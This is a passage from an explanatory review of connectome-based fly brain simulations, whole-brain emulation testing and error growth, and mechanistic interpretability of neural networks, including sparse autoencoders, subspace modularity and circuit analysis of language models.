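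Some of the correct predictions were surprising. One group of taste cells suppressed feeding in both the model and real flies, although researchers had suggested that these cells attract flies to low levels of salt. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons contact the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. Judging by synapse counts alone, both groups should have activated the cell strongly, but the model predicted that only the first would, and recordings confirmed this.

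The model's neurons never fire unless something excites them, so switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. The model therefore failed to identify a cell that probably promotes feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It also failed to identify the role of a neuron called Usnea. When the team disrupted a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, flies behaved as if the cell had been silenced. Usnea probably acts through chemicals that the model leaves out.

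These were mostly yes-or-no questions about two fairly simple behaviours, which is partly why the fly's wiring gave better predictions than the worm's did in Randi and colleagues' atlas. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Still, the result is good evidence that the pattern of connections can matter much more than the differences between cells, at least for some reflexes.

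Near-decomposability may also have helped. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* calculates that small, largely independent sets of neurons best describe the fly brain's activity, and that stimulating one set has little effect on the others. If real brains work this way, a model can get feeding right while getting much else wrong, even though graph analyses find short paths between almost any two neurons, along which errors could spread throughout the brain. The calculations rest on assumptions about how connections turn into effects, so they need to be checked by stimulating living neurons.

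### Training a model inside the wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let cell types differ. Their motion-detection model, mentioned earlier, has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 adjustable numbers. All neurons of one type share a resting voltage and a response speed, and all connections from one type to another share a strength per synapse. They set these numbers by training the model on video clips, without using recordings from neurons. A small second network, which couldn't detect motion on its own, turned the model neurons' activity into an estimate of movement.

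The team trained 50 versions of the model with the same wiring. The ten best, combined, correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to brightening or dimming light. Versions with random settings also did well on this, so the wiring and the signs of the connections probably determine most of this response. Predicting which direction of movement a cell responds to most strongly also required training.

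Even then, good performance on the task didn't guarantee the right mechanism. In real flies, the T4c cell type responds to upward motion. In the trained models, it preferred upward motion in some versions, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The average task error was 5.297 for the correct versions and 5.316 for the reversed ones, a difference of less than half a percent. The network that read out the movement had presumably learned to decode the reversed cells. One recording from a real T4c cell is enough to rule out the reversed versions, but more training on the task might not rule them out.

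The number of cell types mattered too. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one, and doing the same for a related cell called T5, did not worsen the predictions, but merging all the excitatory types into one and all the inhibitory types into another made them as poor as those from random settings. Shiu and colleagues' single rule for all neurons would therefore probably not work for motion detection, which depends on delays that differ between cells.

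### From brains to bodies

A model of the brain alone can't show whether its output would move a fly sensibly, because the circuits that drive the legs and wings are mostly in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing.

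*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends Shiu and colleagues' approach to another such map. The new model has 172,433 simulated neurons and keeps every setting of the original brain model. The study adds a learning rule in which dopamine weakens the output synapses of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. As the simulated fly forages, the rule shifts the mushroom body's output from approach to avoidance, and the fly turns away from the odour. One short rule for one kind of synapse was enough to produce simple learning, which the original model lacked.

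In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu now works, attracted much more attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company had announced an "uploaded" fly brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest and describes how the system works:

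1. Taste, smell or virtual dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model.
2. The model computes the brain's response over 15 milliseconds.
3. The activity of a handful of output neurons sets simple commands, such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers turn the commands into movements of a body with 87 joints, and the new position changes what the fly senses.

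The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a fly's brain. The simulated fly also has a visual system, based on Lappalainen and colleagues' model, but Eon Systems calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. The company says the results don't prove that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

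After the release of the male connectome, other people made videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. In a popular one, the fly had learned a single track of Beat Saber and made little use of what it saw. Others trained such flexible software on top of the connectome that he considered the wiring irrelevant.

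Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, quotes sceptics' complaint that biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find that models joining the worm's neurons to a simulated body can now reproduce some basic behaviours. They also scored models of several animals on ten aspects of realism, and none did well on all ten. Randi and colleagues' atlas helps explain why the wiring diagram alone hasn't been enough to build a convincing digital worm.

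### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon Systems' announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues posted *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a physical model of a fly's body through an artificial network, and trained the combination with deep learning. The model fly walked realistically. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't have supplied the ability to coordinate six of them.

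Simple arithmetic shows how training can hide a wrong part. Suppose that a leg needs a command equal to 6 times some sensory signal. If the connectome multiplies the signal by 2, training can set the next stage to multiply by 3. If a different connectome multiplies it by −0.5, training can set the next stage to −12:

2 × 3 = 6

−0.5 × −12 = 6

The leg moves identically in both cases. Real networks have many signals and aren't simple multipliers, but the same thing happens as long as the middle part preserves the information needed to move the legs and the trained part is flexible enough to decode it. Behaviour that looks right is therefore poor evidence that the middle part is modelled correctly.

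The criticism applies most clearly to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's connectome into a controller and trains it to move a virtual body. Because the controller is trained, good walking can't show that the fly's own wiring was responsible. In Eon Systems' fly, the separate controllers produce the gait, so the brain model should be judged on whether it triggers turning, grooming and eating at the right moments. The criticism is weaker against Shiu and colleagues' original model, because they adjusted only one number and shuffling the wiring nearly always stopped the model from working.

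Brunton told The Transmitter that researchers "need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work". The sphinx doesn't show that wiring is irrelevant to how flies walk. The fly's wiring might still let a controller learn faster, or cope better with rough ground, than a worm's would. To find out, researchers can swap in the worm's connectome or a shuffled one, repeat the training and compare the results. They can also silence a neuron in the model and check whether the simulated fly loses the same ability as a real fly with that neuron silenced.

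### Does emulation require understanding?

Hanson expects decent models of each cell type to be enough, given a good scan. The fly results partly support him. A single model for all cells was enough for feeding and grooming, and a few numbers per cell type were enough for motion. Finding a separate rule for each of the male fly's 11,691 cell types would be an enormous job, but far fewer rules could be enough, because researchers distinguish many types mainly by their shape and connections, which a scan already records.

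Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone will emulate a human brain without first understanding how it works. Hanson's approach requires a list describing every kind of component, and Byrnes's a list describing what every circuit does. Hanson's list would be much shorter if evolution had built many different circuits from a few standard cells. Byrnes suspects that the two lists are about equally long because the brain has so many odd cell mechanisms, such as dendrites that release transmitter.

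He also argues that the number of circuit functions can't exceed the low thousands, since people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. But the gene count doesn't firmly set this limit, because genes work in combinations. Twenty genes that are each on or off could label over a million cell types, and such combinations could probably specify many circuits too.

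Byrnes's stronger argument is that a failed simulation is hard to fix unless modellers know what the circuit is supposed to do. If they know, they can keep changing the model until it does that. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a poor match comes from a trivial omission or a fatal one. The neurons that trigger milk release took decades to model, even though researchers knew exactly which bursts they were trying to reproduce.

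Koene has moved towards this view. In a podcast interview, he called it a bit naive to think that knowing the underlying mechanisms and scanning enough of the brain would be sufficient, because researchers have to check that they collected the right data and used the right model. He said they need to know that a simulated hippocampus works like a human hippocampus before they can ask whether it is a particular person's. He still thinks they don't have to understand everything about that person. Sandberg and Bostrom had conceded part of this in 2008, when they wrote that emulation needs some functional understanding to identify the relevant data and test the results.

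The case of Usnea suggests a middle position, in which a theory is useful for checking an emulation but not required. Shiu and colleagues discovered that their model was wrong about this neuron because earlier experiments had shown how silencing it affects feeding. They didn't need a theory of why the fly has such a cell. Checking an emulation requires knowing what the real parts do under many conditions, and a large enough set of experiments could show this without explaining it. But there are too many possible experiments to try them all, and a theory makes the search much shorter. In this case, somebody had to suspect neuropeptides before testing for them.

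Others hope to learn the mapping from recordings, most directly by training an artificial network on a person's behaviour and brain activity until it predicts both. Byrnes objects that the network would lack a childhood memory the person never recalled during the recording, whereas a scan of the synapses might contain it. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly argue that a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make something up if asked about an event the diary doesn't mention.

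One proposal is to learn how structure determines function in worms, young zebrafish and flies. Researchers would record and stimulate as many neurons as possible, then map the wiring and key molecules of the same animals. A model trained on both kinds of data could then estimate the properties of neurons in a larger brain from a scan alone. Something like this is probably necessary because a living brain can't be kept under a microscope for years, as dead tissue can. Even in the easiest animals, recordings so far cover only about half of the worm's neurons and 80% of the young zebrafish's brain, and they are usually too slow to catch single spikes.

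The transfer to people is untested. The largest piece of human cortex mapped at this resolution measures about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A mapping learned from fish could also fail to account for the features that distinguish human cells, such as their larger and more elaborate dendrites.

### Which errors cancel and which grow

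Any emulation will get many details slightly wrong. As with the substitute neurons in Chalmers's thought experiment, independent errors tend to cancel and shared ones don't. Suppose that a neuron averages 1,000 inputs of equal size, and that the model gets the strength of each one wrong by a typical 30%, independently of the rest:

30% / √1,000 ≈ 0.95%

The average is off by only about 1%. But if the model also makes every input 5% too strong, perhaps because it omits a neuromodulator, the average is 5% too high no matter how many inputs there are. An imprecise scan might therefore do less harm than omitting one neuromodulator. However, a single adjustment can correct a shared error once someone notices it, much as Shiu and colleagues set the strength of all synapses with one number.

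The cancellation is less reassuring when excitation and inhibition nearly balance, as they often do in the cortex. With 1,000 excitatory inputs and 900 inhibitory ones, each of size 1, the net input is 100. Independent errors of 30% in each input add up to about 13, or 13% of the net input. If every excitatory input is 5% too strong and the inhibitory inputs are accurate, the error is 50, or half of the net input.

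Errors can also grow over time. Assume that activity in some circuit is so sensitive that any difference doubles every 20 milliseconds. An error of one part in a million then becomes:

2²⁰ / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.05

If the error in a simulation starts at about a millionth of the signal and doubles every 20 milliseconds, it will be as large as the signal after 0.4 seconds. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller delays this by only 0.2 seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics.

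They suggest a softer standard of keeping the model's errors smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy's activity would then be practically indistinguishable from activity the original might have produced. An emulation could therefore match a person's typical behaviour but not the exact sequence of their spikes. A shared bias is more serious because it can change the typical behaviour.

### How to test an emulation

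Zanichelli and colleagues argue that emulation lacks agreed standards of success, and call for three kinds of test. A model should predict neural activity it wasn't fitted to, produce the right behaviour in a body, and respond correctly when someone stimulates or silences its parts. The digital sphinx walks convincingly, but as a model of a fly it would surely fail the third test, since it has no fly neurons to silence. If errors double every 20 milliseconds, even an excellent model will soon mispredict individual spikes, so over longer periods a fair version of the first test has to compare patterns and probabilities.

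They also propose minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, covering its connections, share of neurons, cell types, capacity to change with experience, detail within neurons, neuromodulators and time resolution. A "whole-brain" model must include at least 90% of the neurons. Meeting the requirements makes a model a candidate but does not show how accurate it is.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes two sets of tests for a human emulation. One set compares network activity, including how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how strongly cells fire together and how they respond to a stimulus. These tests can expose faults in the computing as well as in the biology. For example, time steps that are too large can make simulated neurons fire together artificially. Halving the steps reduces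 the problem but roughly doubles the computation.

The other set uses psychological tests of memory, planning, language, attention and movement, along with questions about personal memories. The copy should match the original person's profile rather than score well, so if the person has dyslexia, the copy should have it too. Personal memories should be tested separately because a scan that misses some synapses could erase particular memories while leaving general abilities intact.

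A person's answers have a noise ceiling, just as a neuron's responses do. If someone takes the same test twice and gives the same answer to 90% of the questions, a perfect copy would match the first attempt only about 90% of the time. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the copy soon after the scan, before its new circumstances change its personality and goals. They consider passing every test necessary but not sufficient. Researchers have not yet agreed on the tests or the passing scores.

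The Carboncopies Foundation's Brain Emulation Challenge offers a stricter test of methods for reconstructing brains. Researchers receive data from an artificial brain and try to reconstruct it. The organisers know its true structure, so they can check each part of the reconstruction directly, which nobody can do with a living human brain. A method that succeeds might still fail on real tissue if real neurons depend on something the artificial ones lack.

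## Neurons, features and subspaces in artificial networks

Artificial networks lack most of the obstacles that make brains hard to emulate. Every unit applies a known function to its inputs, so its noise ceiling is 100%, and copying a network is as easy as copying a file. If a network is still hard to understand, noise and unrecorded chemistry can't be the reason. How legible it is depends heavily on which parts someone tries to describe.

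### Why single units are poor components

Early researchers examined units one at a time, much as neuroscientists had examined neurons. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review why this didn't work well. Like neurons with mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, which carry information from one word to another in a language model, have the same problem, and whole layers seem too coarse. A unit's formula is exact, but a reader can't tell from it alone what the output means, because the inputs usually come from many other units that are just as hard to interpret.

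The superposition hypothesis, that networks store more features than they have units, offers an explanation. Storing features this way works as long as few are active at once. Suppose that two units have to store three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results:

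| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference from the overlapping directions. They do no harm if the next layer turns negative numbers into zero, as layers in many networks do. But when A and B are active together, each reading is only half the feature's strength, and when all three are active they cancel out. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide only 0.7% of the time, so the network can represent a third feature with only occasional errors. Someone who looked only at unit 1 would see −0.5 for both B and C and couldn't tell them apart.

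Sharkey and colleagues caution that researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature, and that superposition may be a useful picture rather than a correct theory. Some networks represent some things in ways that don't correspond to directions.

### How sparse autoencoders look for features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the features from the activations. Let x be the list of activations in one layer. The encoder calculates a strength z for each candidate feature, and the decoder rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions d in proportion to those strengths:

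z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

W, b, c and the directions are numbers that the SAE learns, and f usually turns negative values into zero. Training minimises:

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. These SAEs had 73,728 features, 32 for every number in x, and about 80 to 320 could be active at a time.

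Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against, so researchers score SAEs indirectly:

- **Reconstruction** measures how much of the variance in x the SAE reproduces, or how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x.
- **Automated interpretability** asks a language model to describe a feature from passages that activate it. A model then uses the description to judge where the feature is active in other passages.
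- **Sparse probing** tests whether one feature, or a few, can detect a known concept such as positive sentiment.
- **Causal editing** tests whether changing some features alters one attribute in the model's answers and leaves others alone.

### Features that depend on the method

Reconstructions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave out information the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A bigger dictionary of features would reduce the error, but in the limit it would become a lookup table with one entry for every activation pattern rather than an explanation.

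The features also change with the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Others overlapped with existing features, and some of these seemed to combine several simpler ones. When the team trained a second SAE on the first SAE's directions, a feature for "Einstein" split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

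The sparsity penalty helps explain these combinations. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing a blue square with two features of strength 1 adds 2λ to the penalty. A single "blue square" feature pointing midway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE can therefore reach a lower loss with nine combinations than with the six features that the network uses.

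Even the random numbers that start the training affect which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that SAEs with different starting points shared only 30% of their features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, the share of closely matching features rose to 29%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has settled on particular features.

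Two features can point the same way and still be active in different places. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested image networks by removing a feature, separately removing its closest match from another sparse autoencoder (SAE), and comparing the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE.

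### Scores that random networks can match

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Although these models had learned nothing about language, their SAE features often scored about as well on automated interpretability as those from the trained models. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained model but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

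A random network still tends to respond similarly whenever the same word appears, so an SAE can find an easily described feature such as "the word *dog*". Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. The standard score barely reflected this difference.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They fixed its directions at random, fixed its encoder at random, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. The scores barely fell:

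| Score | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction on movement still leaves a direction considerable room to learn. It requires a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), so the learned direction can reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start.

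The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had mixed practical results at best. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 studies led by Smith and by Wu in which SAEs underperformed on practical tasks, and one led by Kantamneni in which they generalised poorly. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which a single feature tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the dataset's official labels did. More often, no small set of features matches the concept someone needs. For example, SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful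 requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one.

### What defenders can reply

Some of these critics still think SAEs are worth using. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". In the title of a paper cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Kenny Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. This makes sense because someone who already knows the concept can train a detector directly on labelled examples, whereas an SAE can point to possible concepts that nobody thought to label, though each then needs a separate test.

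The random controls also cast more doubt on the scores than on the features. Even if random controls can score well by chance, some features may have scored well because they are legible. Li's test is harder to pass by chance, and no pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. These controls were easy to reject, since a random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions will hardly ever be close to a given feature, but they do show that the test doesn't pass every pair.

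*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply to the objection about random starting points. The team trained 96 SAEs on OpenAI's older GPT-2 model and checked how often each feature reappeared, counting any direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, though for a smaller dictionary and a different model. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or nearly none. Removing the unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for their being active less often. Descriptions of the unstable features also mentioned fragments of words far more often.

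The unstable features also lay in a similar region of the activation space from run to run. Different SAEs may represent the same region with different axes, just as one can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. If so, the region, or subspace, is a better candidate component than any single feature inside it.

### Separating tasks into subspaces

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such subspaces directly. They ask whether a change of coordinates can divide a network's activity into one block for function A, another for function B and a remainder. They allow three increasingly flexible changes. Suppose that two units carry two signals, a and b:

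| Level | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | How to separate the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a | b | Assign each unit to a function |
| Rotated | 0.71a − 0.71b | 0.71a + 0.71b | Rotate the axes by 45 degrees |
| Linear | a + 0.8b | 0.6b | Subtract 4/3 of unit 2 from unit 1 to get a |

In the last row, the two signals lie along directions 37 degrees apart. No rotation can align both with perpendicular axes, so separating them also requires stretching or slanting the axes. The levels are nested because every assignment of units is a special case of a rotation (allowing for reflections), and every rotation is a special case of a linear map.

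The main tests used recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. Each had 256 units and had learned 11 simple tasks. Saha and colleagues compared a task called Anti, in which the network responds in the opposite direction to a stimulus, with DM1, in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. At every time step they converted the activity to the new coordinates, set one task's block to zero, converted the result back and let the network continue. They scored the damage with an index:

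index = (smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

In a separate experiment, networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus with about 87% accuracy. Removing the motion block cut accuracy by 36 percentage points on motion and 4 on colour. Removing the colour block cut it by 31 points on colour and 3 on motion. The index for these averages is 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27 (negative results count as zero). This is better than it looks, because guessing between two answers still gives 50% accuracy, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37.

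The results for Anti and DM1 depended on the units' activation function. Softplus outputs are always positive and have no upper limit, while tanh outputs level off at −1 and 1.

| Separation | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units, sorted by which task affects them more | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for the right units raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. Someone silencing units one group at a time would have concluded that the tanh networks had no separable parts, although a rotation reveals a clear double dissociation. Answers counted as correct within a range covering a fifth of the circle, so random guessing would score about 20% and the index could hardly exceed 0.8, a limit the softplus networks came close to. These networks' linear score is slightly below their rotation score, even though a linear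 map can do anything a rotation can, so the training didn't always find the best map.

The separation was specific to tasks with little in common. When DM1 was paired with a version that added a delay, or with one in which the network had to ignore some stimuli, the index never exceeded 0.052. This is expected if these tasks share mechanisms, but the evidence for strong separation then comes from only one of the 55 possible pairs of tasks.

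### Evidence from retrieval

In pretrained image and language models, Saha and colleagues tested retrieval instead of ablation. For images, they trained a content block to place pictures of the same scene close together and a style block to do the same for pictures in the same artistic style. They then looked up each test picture's 99 nearest neighbours. With a linear map in the image model Swin-Base, the style block retrieved 16 times as many style matches as the content block, and the content block retrieved about five times as many scene matches as the style block. Assigning whole units to the blocks instead gave ratios of only 1.1 and 1.02. Most other kinds of image model gave similar results, but the widely used ResNets did not.

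In language models, linear maps likewise separated sentences with the same grammar from sentences with the same meaning. Fedorenko and colleagues did not find a region for grammar in the human brain, but grammar and meaning could share all their units and still occupy different subspaces.

Retrieval shows that the information is separable, but not that the model uses it separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a standard method found a single direction that explained 77% of the variance in the motion signal, and another that did nearly as well for colour. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues suggest ablation as the next step for the image and language models.

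### Does a change of coordinates find modules or create them?

A flexible enough map might produce a separation that has little to do with how the network works. Saha and colleagues ran several checks on this:

- **Random maps** with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on motion and colour, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps.
- **Maps trained on shuffled answers** scored 0.010.
- **Shuffled labels for the images** left content and style almost completely unseparated.
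- **Content and category** did not separate in images of handwritten digits. This is the right result, because anyone who knows exactly what a digit looks like also knows which digit it is.

Random maps are a weak baseline, since a few random directions out of 256 will rarely carry much of either signal. The overlapping tasks are a stronger check because the method had real answers to learn from and still found no separation. One weakness is that during training the team kept whichever version produced the largest intended drops, which are part of the final score. Testing on new trials limits this problem, and such selection seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.261 versus 0.010.

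The maps therefore seem to find separations that the networks' activity already supports. But the researchers choose which two functions to separate, and a different pair gets a different map. Nobody has yet shown that one set of coordinates divides all 11 tasks at once, and Saha and colleagues leave divisions into more than two functions for later work. Removing the remainder from the motion and colour networks cut accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so both tasks rely on something outside their own blocks. The motion block also shows only where to intervene to disrupt judgements of motion, not how the network makes them.

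### Training networks to have separable parts

Ordinary training separates some functions. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, and then searched for the weights that each one needed. In one type of recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2% but left accuracy on the second at 100%. The network had learned addition twice, in separate weights, so a description of its parts would have to list two adders where an engineer would use one.

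Other researchers have changed the training itself. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every unit a position in space and added a penalty for long connections:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of each connection's length × the size of its weight)

They also swapped units within a layer when this shortened the connections. The idea resembles the wiring cost in Clune and colleagues' simulated evolution. A network that had to calculate two unrelated formulas split into two visible halves, one for each formula.

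Visible modules don't always perform separate functions. A network trained to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59 formed three modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to a majority vote.

The penalty reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, or a third more errors. On three sets of formulas, the prediction error rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, although it stayed small in absolute terms.

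Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a similar penalty to networks that learned by trial and error to move through small grids. Modules formed for different axes of movement. Disabling one module in a three-dimensional grid cut forward and backward moves by 83%, and disabling one in another network cut up and down moves by 95%. By the time modules appeared, the networks' success rates had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two obstacle-avoidance tasks, but by only 0.8% in a task that involved reaching the correct key. The networks also ended up with at most about a tenth of their original parameters, so they need less computation and there is less to interpret.

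These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so we can infer little from the figures about how much the same penalty would reduce performance in a large language model. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train directly for interpretable activations have performed worse than ordinary training and still let superposition "sneak through".

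## Circuit explanations of language models tested by intervention

A feature or subspace is only one part of a network, and explaining an answer also requires knowing how the parts work together. In an explanation called a circuit, researchers identify a few components, assign each a role, and claim that together they produce some behaviour, so a reader can ignore the rest of the network. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: split the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. Testing is much easier than in a brain because researchers can change any activation while the model runs.

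### How a model completes a repeated phrase

If a language model reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it will probably continue with "Sally". In general, after "A B … A", the model predicts "B". Two attention heads in different layers are enough to do this.

Each word in the text has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. An attention head working at one word forms a query there, and compares it with a key at each word so far. The better a key matches, the more the head copies of that word's value, a third set of numbers. The two heads work like this:

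1. The previous-token head, working at "Sally", copies information from the word just before it. The stream at "Sally" now contains a record that the preceding word was "Aunt".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, works at the second "Aunt". Its query stands for "Aunt", and its keys come from the records of preceding words, so the best match is at "Sally".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the word "Sally" into the stream at the second "Aunt".
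4. The model's last step turns this into a higher score for "Sally" as the next word.

The head converts match scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Counting punctuation marks, the example has 14 tokens. If "Sally" scores 5 and the other 13 score 0, the weight on "Sally" is:

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 13) = 148 / 161 ≈ 92%

This explanation is legible because the two roles can be described briefly and apply to any pair of words. A 2022 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main way language models learn from examples in their prompts.

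### Three tests of a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described a larger circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others pass on this information, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two induction heads also take part, but here they signal the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next word, so knowing what a head does in one task doesn't establish what it does in another.

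Researchers test a circuit mainly with two kinds of intervention, ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution. Setting the component's output to zero is a crude way to do this because later layers may rely on its usual value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and inserts an activation from one run into the other. If the answer changes to fit the prompt the activation came from, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

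Let F be the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. M is the whole model and C is the circuit alone, with every other head ablated. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model still match after researchers remove the same set of components, K, from both. The gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K within the circuit.
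- **Minimality:** every component in the circuit matters, at least once some of the others are gone.

Completeness is necessary because a model may contain two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough to perform the task. A circuit that includes only one copy is faithful, but removing that copy disables the circuit while the model still works.

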